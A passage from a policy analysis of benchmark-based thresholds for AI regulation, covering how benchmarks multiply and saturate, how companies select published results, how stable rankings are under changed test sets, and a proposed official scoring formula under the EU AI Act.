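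The main argument against covering these models is that they mostly help people who are already experts. A chatbot can explain each step to a beginner, whereas the user of a protein model has to know what to ask it and how to use the answer in a laboratory. This argument is weaker now that general AI agents can operate specialised software for their users. Another objection is that university laboratories, which develop many biological models, could not afford the duties written for the largest AI companies. That is a good reason to give narrow models lighter duties, such as a risk assessment before release, but not to ignore the few that are dangerous.

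### Choosing a test because it measures a danger

Separate thresholds for each type of risk are a kind of any-benchmark rule, because one result is enough to cover a model. They avoid the absurd results of the Sudoku example only if the regulator starts with a specific harm, such as the creation of a dangerous pathogen, and then looks for a test on which a high score is evidence that a model could contribute to that harm. A test does not qualify just because somebody has published it and researchers use it.

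A benchmark's subject is also not enough to show whether it measures danger. A small protein model will easily beat most chatbots at predicting how stable an enzyme is, which may be valuable to a detergent company, but this is almost no evidence that the model could help somebody cause an epidemic. A law that treated every biology benchmark as a test of danger would again cover models for abilities that have little to do with danger.

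Comparing a model's result with that of the most advanced general model is also a poor way to judge danger. A narrow model could match the leading chatbots at a dangerous task and still be harmless if they are bad at it, or fall well short of them and still be dangerous if they are very good at it. A danger test needs a fixed level, based on how much help would make a serious difference to an attacker. Experts may disagree about that level, but they would at least be disagreeing about the harm that the law is trying to prevent.

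The list would also have to stay fairly short, because each added test is another chance to cover a harmless model by mistake.

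## Records of how benchmarks multiply, wear out and are chosen for publication

Researchers publish benchmarks much faster than any regulator could assess them, but most never gain more than a handful of users. Whether new benchmarks could bring small models under an open-ended law therefore depends largely on the law's rules for which tests count.

### How many benchmarks appear, and how many catch on

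Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues published an early large count of benchmarks in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). They found 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing with at least one result on Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Only 51% had results from three or more different dates. Among language datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. The sample left out benchmarks with no reported results, so the true share of neglected benchmarks was probably higher.

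*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Chao Wang, 2026) gives the best recent count of benchmarks for language models and the systems built around them. It started with 1.15 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. A simple classifier selected the 15% of each month's papers that looked most relevant. A language model then screened their abstracts, read the full texts of the papers that passed, and kept those that introduced or substantially updated a reusable test.

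| Year | Benchmark papers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 861 |
| 2024 | 2,735 |
| 2025 | 5,277 |
| 2026, January to August | 5,734 |

The 2026 figure is about 24 papers a day, 75% more than in the same months of 2025. In those eight months of 2026, 528 papers tested mathematics or formal reasoning, where small models have done unusually well. Wang classed only 39% of the 2026 papers as general or cross-domain.

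These are counts of papers, and two papers can describe versions of the same benchmark. Wang checked 100 of the selected papers and found that 99 belonged, but this does not show how many the classifier missed, especially from the early years, when researchers used different terms. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a smaller catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, shows the opposite trend, with fewer new benchmarks in 2024 and 2025 than at the peak in 2023. Safety may be an exception, or the catalogue may not yet include all recent work. Only seven of the 195 reach its "Popular" tier.

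*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks that appeared in at least one. Wang's total for 2022 to 2025 is 9,033 papers, so even if all 190 benchmarks had come from those papers, only about 2% of the papers would have had a benchmark in a developer's report. The real share is smaller, since some of the 190 are surely older. But many of the papers are so recent that their benchmarks have had little time to be adopted.

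Benchmarks also multiply within a single field. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 different benchmarks used in 152 papers on models for satellite images and maps. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, and about a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks.

If a law with an any-benchmark rule counted every published benchmark, a small model would have thousands of chances to match. But a match only becomes known when somebody runs the test on both models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, only 49,865, or 1.4%, had a result. Most of the matches that could bring a small model under such a law are therefore undiscovered,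 and anyone with a reason to look could find more.

### What "commonly used" could mean

SB 1047 limited its trigger to benchmarks "commonly used" to measure leading models. A court or regulator would need to measure how commonly a benchmark is used, and the obvious methods produce very different lists of benchmarks.

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) scored the institutions behind the benchmarks in a public registry of 248, combining citations with GitHub stars, a sign of interest among programmers. Influence was extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one institution has everything. Citations are also easy to count, so a legal definition could use a citation threshold to keep its list of benchmarks short. But citations take time to accumulate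 and are never lost, so the list would fill up with old tests. Akhtar and colleagues found that heavily cited benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the association was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the benchmarks' age.

Developers' release reports are closer to the wording of SB 1047, because they show which benchmarks people use to compare leading models. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as commonly used if it appeared in at least two of five recent release reports, those for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. Akhtar and colleagues required five reports out of 61. Neither threshold has any special justification, and one chosen by a legislature would be just as arbitrary.

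The choice matters a great deal. *SLR-Eval* (2026) lists the public coding benchmarks in 39 releases of leading general-purpose models by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between October 2025 and October 2026. There are 26 of them. The last column below applies an any-benchmark rule to a small model with a 2% chance of matching the reference on each test, assuming that the tests are independent:

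| Meaning of "commonly used" | Coding benchmarks that count | Chance that the rule covers the model |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one release | 26 | 41% |
| Used by at least two developers | 12 | 22% |
| Used by at least three developers | 8 | 15% |
| Used by all six developers | 3 | 6% |
| In more than half of the releases | 2 | 4% |

Coding tests resemble one another, so the true chances would probably be lower and closer together. Still, a drafter could remove more than half of the list by adding "by at least two developers".

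According to these counts, the average release reported 4.4 of the 26 benchmarks, and any two releases shared an average of only 1.7. Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer's command line, appeared in 34 of the 39 releases and accounts for nearly half of that overlap. Eight benchmarks appeared in only one release. If a law relied on a single company's report, the result would depend heavily on which company it was.

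A new benchmark can also become common quickly. DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks that *SLR-Eval* dates to 2026, appeared in 18 of the releases, and all six developers used it. A new test can therefore count under the legal definition within a year, even if "commonly used" is read strictly.

The benchmarks that developers include in their announcements are unlikely to be tests like Sudoku-Extreme. A company releasing its best model has little reason to advertise a benchmark on which a tiny program beats that model. A legal definition that counted only benchmarks used by several leading developers would therefore probably exclude most of the narrow tests that cause the worry about small models. But the largest companies would then decide, through the results they choose to announce, which tests can bring a competitor under the law.

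A legislature could take this power away from developers by counting only benchmarks that independent testers run. But independent results are patchy and often late. In the data that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, so there was usually nothing to compare it with. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds that the scores of leading models come mostly from the companies themselves and that independent checks follow weeks to months later.

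### How worn-out tests let small models catch up

A benchmark that was hard enough to separate the leading models when it became popular may later stop doing so. Once a test is saturated, even a moving standard like the EU's is in effect fixed on that test, because no model can score above 100%. Smaller models then reach the standard as training methods improve.

Benchmarks can wear out very quickly. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

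SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real problems in software projects, followed a similar course. *SLR-Eval* reports that the top score rose from 4.4% at first to 79.2% in December 2025 and 97% in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The AI-run audit by Wang and colleagues found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks, so 97% is about as high as one could expect from a fair attempt. Yet the benchmark appeared in 16 of the 39 releases, from five of the six developers. Some of these releases came before OpenAI's announcement, but a benchmark can clearly remain in common use after it stops being informative.

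Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how widespread benchmark saturation is. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the gap's statistical uncertainty to get a ratio R, then calculate the index exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when the two scores clearly differ. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation.

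The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on one assumption. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only the square root of n, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. If the best model scores 97% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 94%, their index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.005, which counts as very low. When they recalculated the index with the actual question counts, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their estimate of how many benchmarks are saturated.

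They also found that hiding the questions did not seem to help, although only four of the 60 tests were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean less uncertainty in the formula. Age made less difference than one might expect. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

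When the five best models saturate a benchmark, the best specialised small model can sometimes match them while ordinary small models still fall well short. On the 2026 AIME questions, where the large models' scores were almost level, VibeThinker-3B kept up with them, but none of the ten other small models in the same paper came within five points of DeepSeek V3.2. If training keeps getting more efficient, more small models should catch up, since the large models' scores can hardly rise.

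According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, and the reports for newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, omit both MMLU and another older test, the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Indian models, which generally trail the frontier, show their strongest results on these two tests. A weaker model can therefore have its best chance of matching the leading models on tests that are no longer reported for them.

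If "commonly used" depends on recent release reports, small developers get some protection, because an abandoned test eventually stops counting as commonly used. This happens slowly and unevenly. HumanEval, a programming test from 2021, still appeared in one of the 39 releases. Once the leading companies stop publishing scores on a test, a regulator that wants to use it has no current reference score and must run the leading models itself. An official rule for retiring worn-out tests would make the timing depend less on what companies choose to publish.

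### How companies choose which results to publish

Companies may leave out a benchmark because it is saturated, it is expensive to run, or their model did badly on it, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. The best evidence of deliberate selection comes from a leaderboard whose records outsiders could partly reconstruct.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model, much as a chess federation rates players. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected data on about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions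 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

Choosing the best of several results raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, or a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

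Real versions also differ in quality, so the gain from selection can be larger. Two versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The paper also simulates the effect, but it gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Some of the gain is legitimate, because a company that tests many versions and releases the best one ends up with a better model.

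The companies that tested most also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixtures with and without Arena data. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved little, so a company could raise its rank on this leaderboard without building a much more capable model.

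LMArena disputed some of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to a statement that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Part of this disagreement may be about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from models with downloadable weights, and their estimates of the two groups' shares of the data, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Several of these researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

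The operators said of private testing that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases, so a company cannot simply report its highest test score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that they did not address the main complaint, which was that a company could still test dozens of versions, release the one that happened to do best and keep the other scores private. He seems to be right. The policy prevents a company from advertising one version's score and releasing another, but it does not remove the advantage of choosing among many versions.

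### How a law could reverse the incentives

All of this selection took place in a market where high scores attract customers. No regulator has yet enforced a benchmark-relative trigger, so nobody has observed how companies would behave if a high score also brought legal duties. For now, one can only ask how the same methods would work if companies wanted low scores.

A developer whose model is close to the legal threshold would want evidence that the model is weak. It could report only the tests on which the model does badly, which would be hard to notice because the average release already leaves out more than 20 of the 26 coding benchmarks. It could also run a noisy test several times and submit the lowest score, which would help it as much as submitting the highest score helps a company on the Arena. It would be even simpler to publish no results.

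Rivals and critics would look for the opposite evidence, and a regulator that wanted to cover the model might too. If the developer lets people download the model, anyone can test it. Under an any-benchmark rule, these opponents have a great advantage because they need only one match and can choose from thousands of published tests. An every-benchmark rule gives the developer the same advantage in looking for a poor result. Under an aggregate rule, both sides would argue about which tests belong in the average.

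A developer and a critic could report different scores for the same model without either of them lying. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported scores for the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Reports often omit the settings that would explain such a difference. Of about 50,000 reported measurements, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. If a developer defended the lower score and a critic the higher one, the regulator would often be unable to tell which test was fairer.

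Commercial pressure would limit how much developers withheld. Weibo advertised VibeThinker by comparing it with much larger models, and a startup that hides its best results gives up that kind of publicity. A company might also hesitate to tell a regulator that its model is mediocre while telling investors that it rivals the best in the world. Whether developers would withhold results depends on how the cost of the legal duties compares with the value of the publicity, and there is no evidence on this yet for small developers. If the duties were expensive enough, some would probably publish fewer results, leaving customers and researchers knowing less about small models than they do now.

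A regulator could avoid much of the selection by running the tests itself, on both models and with the same settings. That would settle disputes about scores, but both sides could still argue over which tests to run, because a phrase like "commonly used" is open to interpretation.

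## Statistical studies of whether rankings survive a change of benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks matters less if models that do well on one nearly always do well on the others. A regulator could then pick almost any ten broad benchmarks and cover much the same models. Researchers have measured how closely results on different benchmarks agree, and have changed the benchmarks to see whether the ranking changes. They mostly find strong agreement between benchmarks for general language models, which supports using combined scores, but they have hardly studied specialised models.

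### What principal component analysis measures

Researchers use principal component analysis to find patterns in a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. They usually rescale the tests first so that all of them have the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If every test ranks the models in roughly the same order, the first component accounts for most of the variation and works like a score for general ability.

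Suppose four models have these results:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.79. When two rescaled tests have a positive correlation r, the first component is their sum and explains (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, which is 89% here. The difference between the tests explains the other 11% and separates C, the better programmer, from D, the better mathematician.

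Adding a specialist that scores 95 in mathematics and 5 in coding lowers the correlation to −0.29. The first component becomes the difference between the two tests, which explains 64% of the variation. In such a small table, one unusual model is enough to keep the first component from reflecting general ability. But if the table had 100 copies of each of the four original models, adding the specialist would only lower the first component's share of the variation from 89% to 88%. A large share therefore shows that specialists are rare in the table, but we can infer very little from it about how a specialist would score.

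### General ability in tables of language models

In one of the first such studies of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a test suite from Stanford. They used factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis that explains scores by a few hidden abilities plus whatever is peculiar to each test. Three factors explained 82% of the variation: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The statistical fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models, but a second method that copes better with small samples produced nearly the same three groups.

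In their results, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 1.11 on the language modelling factor, which covers a whole group of tests, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with 175 billion, scored 0.47. On reasoning, text-davinci-003 had the highest score of all 29 models, 3.58, and GPT-J scored −0.42. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. A law that counted a next-word prediction benchmark could therefore have treated GPT-J as a match for a far more capable model.

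Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger common factor. They took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Their 12 tests all correlated positively with each other, at an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. A single general factor explained 66% of the variation. However, nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that the similarity of the tests may have inflated their figure.

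They also found that the number of parameters explained only about a quarter of the differences in general ability. A small model can therefore be generally capable.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, three components would have explained little more than a third. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Ruan and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

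The models in these studies are now old, but the pattern has persisted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covered 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though many scores were missing. Its method predicted the missing scores using two components, and adding more did not improve the predictions. Models with a higher first component tended to score higher on 131 of the 133 benchmarks. The second component separated subject areas.

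Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also found two main components, in an analysis that Ho and colleagues cite. He called the second one "Claudiness" because the Claude models are strong at coding and weak at vision. His analysis added weak mathematics to this pattern, which a single score does not capture.

Tables of scores that cover several years probably exaggerate the agreement between tests. Newer models score higher on almost every test, which makes any two tests look related. Krakauer (2026) points this out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and groups models by release date. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. As Krakauer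 says, four models are far too few to establish a decline. But a law that compares a model with the most advanced ones of its day depends on agreement within a single period, which figures for several years combined may overstate.

A strong first component can also appear when all the tests come from one field. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the first component explained 95% of the variation among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. This could reflect skill in cybersecurity as easily as general ability, because the table includes no tasks from other fields.

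### What a strong common factor means for a single test

Suppose that general ability explains 75% of the variation on every test, and that the rest is normally distributed and independent from test to test. A model one standard deviation below the reference model in general ability would match it on about 11% of tests. After ten tests, it would have a 69% chance of at least one match, but its chance of matching the reference model's average score across all ten would be less than 1 in 10,000.

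A model two standard deviations below the reference would match it on only 0.7% of tests, but would have a 51% chance of matching it at least once in 100 tests. A common factor as strong as the ones in these studies therefore makes averages reliable, but if a rule covers any model that matches the reference on a single benchmark, it will still cover more models as benchmarks are added.

### One scale for models that took different tests

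Principal component analysis works best on a complete table of scores, but developers rarely run the same tests on their models. Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions, can compare models despite these gaps. It estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, so a student who gets hard questions right can rank above one who gets the same number of easy questions right.

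Ho and colleagues adapted the idea for the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, a model with an ability of 1.5 should score 12%, one with 2 should score 50%, and one with 2.5 should score 88%.

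A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models have results on the benchmarks used for both. Ho and colleagues included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, to ensure enough of these links. The units of the ability scale are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to those two.

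Standard item response theory uses the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score instead, because the individual answers are often not public. With this method, a benchmark counts twice if somebody splits it into two similar halves, so near-copies can distort the index much as they distort a plain average.

Model abilities and benchmark difficulties are estimated together, so a new benchmark can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The new results change the estimated abilities of the models that took the test. Those changes shift the estimated difficulties of older benchmarks, which then shift the scores of other models. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty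 of such tests.

A rough calculation illustrates how much one narrow benchmark could change a model's estimated ability. Suppose a model's results on four equally informative benchmarks all imply an ability of 2.0, and its result on a fifth implies 3.0. If the benchmarks' difficulties stay fixed, the estimate rises to about 2.2, an increase about as large as the gap between the best and tenth-best models in Ho and colleagues' data. If the model already had results on 20 benchmarks, a new result implying 3.0 would raise the estimate by only 0.05, or about a month of progress at the frontier. A regulator could limit the effect by requiring many more than four results.

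A law that used such an index would also have to specify which version counts. Otherwise a model could cross the threshold because of test results for other companies' models.

Ho and colleagues checked their method by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the overall trend doesn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks, but individual models can change rank without affecting the trend.

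Another check compared benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with benchmarks on which none of them had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, a difference of about a fifth of a year's progress that could easily be due to chance. The gap would probably be larger if developers were training heavily for the tests they advertise. A law based on "commonly used" benchmarks would therefore probably not overstate the capability of well-known models by much, but this is weak evidence about a small developer that trains for one test.

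Indexes built from different benchmarks also agree fairly well. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with another across 118 model versions and found a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical order. *Messier* (2026) applied a simple form of item response theory to a separate collection of results for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The resulting scores for 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index.

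These correlations still leave room for disputes. If abilities are roughly normally distributed, two indexes with a rank correlation of 0.97 will order about 7% of pairs of models differently, and at 0.84 this rises to about 18%. Most of these pairs will have similar scores, so the choice of index should matter mainly for models near the legal threshold.

### Changing the tests and watching the ranking

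Leading models are often so close that a small change in the tests can reorder them. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models on every possible set of four SuperGLUE tasks. Six different models came first, and nearly 60 of the 70 sets produced a different top three. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so their scores may have been unusually close.

Their other examples used more varied tests. They ranked 32 image-recognition models on 19 tasks, from identifying flowers to judging distances in a simulated scene. On average, the ranking on a single task had a Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the ranking on the full set, so the two rankings put roughly four out of five pairs of models in the same order. Some tasks correlated negatively with the full set. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, leaving out one test, ListOps, moved a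 model from outside the top three to first place.

Rankings also depend on how difficult the tasks are. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined the effect of running only some of a benchmark's tasks to save money. Random selections usually gave a good ranking, but the worst one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had a rank correlation of −0.19, which means its ranking was slightly closer to the reverse of the right order than to the right order. Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty kept the correlation at 0.56 or higher on every benchmark. This method works less well when a benchmark has few such tasks, as SciCode does.

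Zhang and Hardt tested whether a benchmark suite can be both varied and stable, using seven suites that average scores and 11 that combine rankings. In the suites that average scores, they made changes that should not matter, such as replacing part of a test's answer key with random answers. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test but leaves their order the same. They then measured how far such changes could move models in the overall ranking.

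A ranking by average score can change because the average depends on how widely each test spreads the scores, which may have more to do with the test's design than with the importance of its subject. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on one test and trails by 8 on another, so A has the higher average. Randomising half of the first test's answer key would shrink A's lead on that test to about 5 points, and B would then have the higher average.

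Zhang and Hardt found that the more differently the tests in a suite ranked models, the easier it was to disrupt the suite's overall ranking. When they plotted these two properties against each other, none of the 18 suites did better than a straight line between two artificial extremes, a suite of identical tests and a suite of random rankings. They searched for the most disruptive changes, so accidental ones would usually disrupt a ranking less. The result is still awkward for a legislature, which needs varied tests to judge whether a model is generally capable and a stable ranking to tell companies whether the law applies.

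A weak model can stay away from the top of a ranking even when close competitors change places. Gordienko and colleagues also applied their rigging calculation to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 reasoning tasks. The median model would need to train on 13 of the 24 tasks to come first by average score, and on 22 to come first by win rate.

### How a third model can reverse two others

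In the nine-test example from Zhang and Hardt, a new model broke a tie in win rates. A new model can also reverse two models that were not tied, and the same can happen with average ranks. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests and loses to it on two. Then a third company releases model C, which is worse than both on the first three tests and falls between them on the other two:

| | Order on tests 1 to 3 | Order on tests 4 and 5 | A's average rank | B's average rank |
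|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 1.8 | 1.6 |

A lower average rank is better, so adding C puts B ahead of A, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on three of the five tests. The order by win rate also reverses, because A wins 60% of its comparisons both before and after C is added, while B goes from 40% to 70%. On the last two tests, C ranks between B and A, so B now beats two models on each test and A beats none.

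Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models on the accuracy tests in HELM, a benchmark suite. When they added the rest, the order of the top models changed.

A ranking by average raw score cannot reverse in this way, because each model's average depends only on its own results. The ranking can reverse if the regulator rescales each test by the average and spread of all the tested models' scores. It can also reverse under principal components or Epoch AI's index, since both use the whole table of scores to decide how much each test counts. A drafter who wants to use one of these methods can fix the comparison models and the scaling in advance, then apply the same formula to new models without recalculating it.

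### The specialists missing from the tables

None of these studies of language models includes a model trained for only one task, such as the Sudoku and puzzle solvers HRM and TRM. The closest are CodeLlama and StarCoder in the study by Ruan and colleagues, which were trained mainly to write programs. Both are still language models that can attempt all eight of that study's benchmarks. Including them may be partly why the study found a separate programming component.

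The methods of these studies tend to exclude specialised models. A model that can only fill in grids has no score on most tests, so a researcher who needs a nearly complete table of scores has to drop it. Ho and colleagues also avoided models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, partly because such models would get misleading ability estimates. This is sensible for measuring the progress of general models, but it means that the stability of Epoch AI's index is no evidence about how the index would treat a specialised model.

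Filling in the missing scores with predictions would not help, because a regulator could then mistake a very narrow model for one of the most advanced. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts a model's unknown results from its known ones, using patterns among general models. If HRM's only known score were its result on Sudoku-Extreme, the method would probably predict that HRM was also good at law and programming, because general models that excel at such a hard test usually are.

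Small language models that are strong in one subject, such as VibeThinker-3B, are a better test of the common factor, because they can attempt most benchmarks. A few such models would barely affect the correlations in a table of several hundred models. If many small developers started training models for single subjects, the correlations between benchmarks could fall considerably, and the figures from today's tables would no longer apply.

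## Proposals for an official set of benchmarks

A regulator that names its own tests avoids arguments about which benchmarks are "commonly used", but it has to choose the tests, combine the results, set a threshold and replace tests that are no longer useful. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote the most detailed plan for doing this under the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published it in October 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts.

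The study is advice to the Commission, and according to a notice in it, its recommendations should not be taken as the Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to measure high-impact capabilities but leave open whether that method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

### Choosing the tests

They suggest that a benchmark should meet five criteria:

- It is generally accepted. Signs of this include more than 100 citations and regular use in developers' own comparisons of leading models.
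- It measures general capabilities, or adds a skill that the other tests miss.
- It is not saturated, which they define as the three most capable models all scoring within one percentage point of the maximum.
- Its questions are public and easy to use, at least if developers are to test their own models.
- It is affordable. As a rough guide, a run should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up and complete.

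The suggested suite has six benchmarks. Four are the tests in the table of 33 models: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. The other two are a 50-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified and the "lite" version of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Both measure how well a model carries out longer tasks with software tools.

These criteria would probably exclude a test like Sudoku-Extreme, but only if somebody decided that skill at Sudoku is weak evidence of general ability. Sudoku-Extreme does add a skill that the other tests don't measure. A citation count might not exclude it either, because researchers can cite the paper that introduced it just for its HRM model.

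### The scoring formula

The regulator would keep a table of results for many models, from weak to strong, on every test in the suite. It would rescale the results on each test by their average and spread, then use the first principal component to set the weights. With the four tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues ran, the weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. To get a model's combined score, the regulator would multiply each result by its test's weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

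Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1, so the combined score can range from −5.25 to 4.90. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' results on it varied least. After the rescaling, the four tests contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each.

A model would have high-impact capabilities if its score reached that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, and its score would set the threshold at 0.99. They add that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. A threshold at GPT-4o's score would cover nine of the 33 models, while one at the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, would cover only two.

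Suppose a small developer builds a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at everything else:

| Test | Specialist | GPT-4o | Specialist's gain or loss against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.735 | −0.87 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.30 | 0.439 | −0.45 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.95 | 0.476 | +1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.60 | 0.902 | −0.60 |

The specialist's combined score is about 0.14, so the rule does not cover it, although its mathematics result is double GPT-4o's. Even a perfect mathematics result would raise the score only to 0.26. HRM, which cannot attempt any of these tests, would get −5.25 if the regulator counted each missing result as zero.

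This result depends on mathematics being only one test in four. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version of the formula for a wide audience, which in their example is almost exactly a plain average. On a plain average, the specialist scores 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.64. If the regulator added a second mathematics test on which both models did as well as on the first, the specialist would average 0.64 and GPT-4o 0.61, so the specialist would be covered. The criterion that a new test should add something to the existing ones is therefore essential to the scheme.

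### Screening in steps

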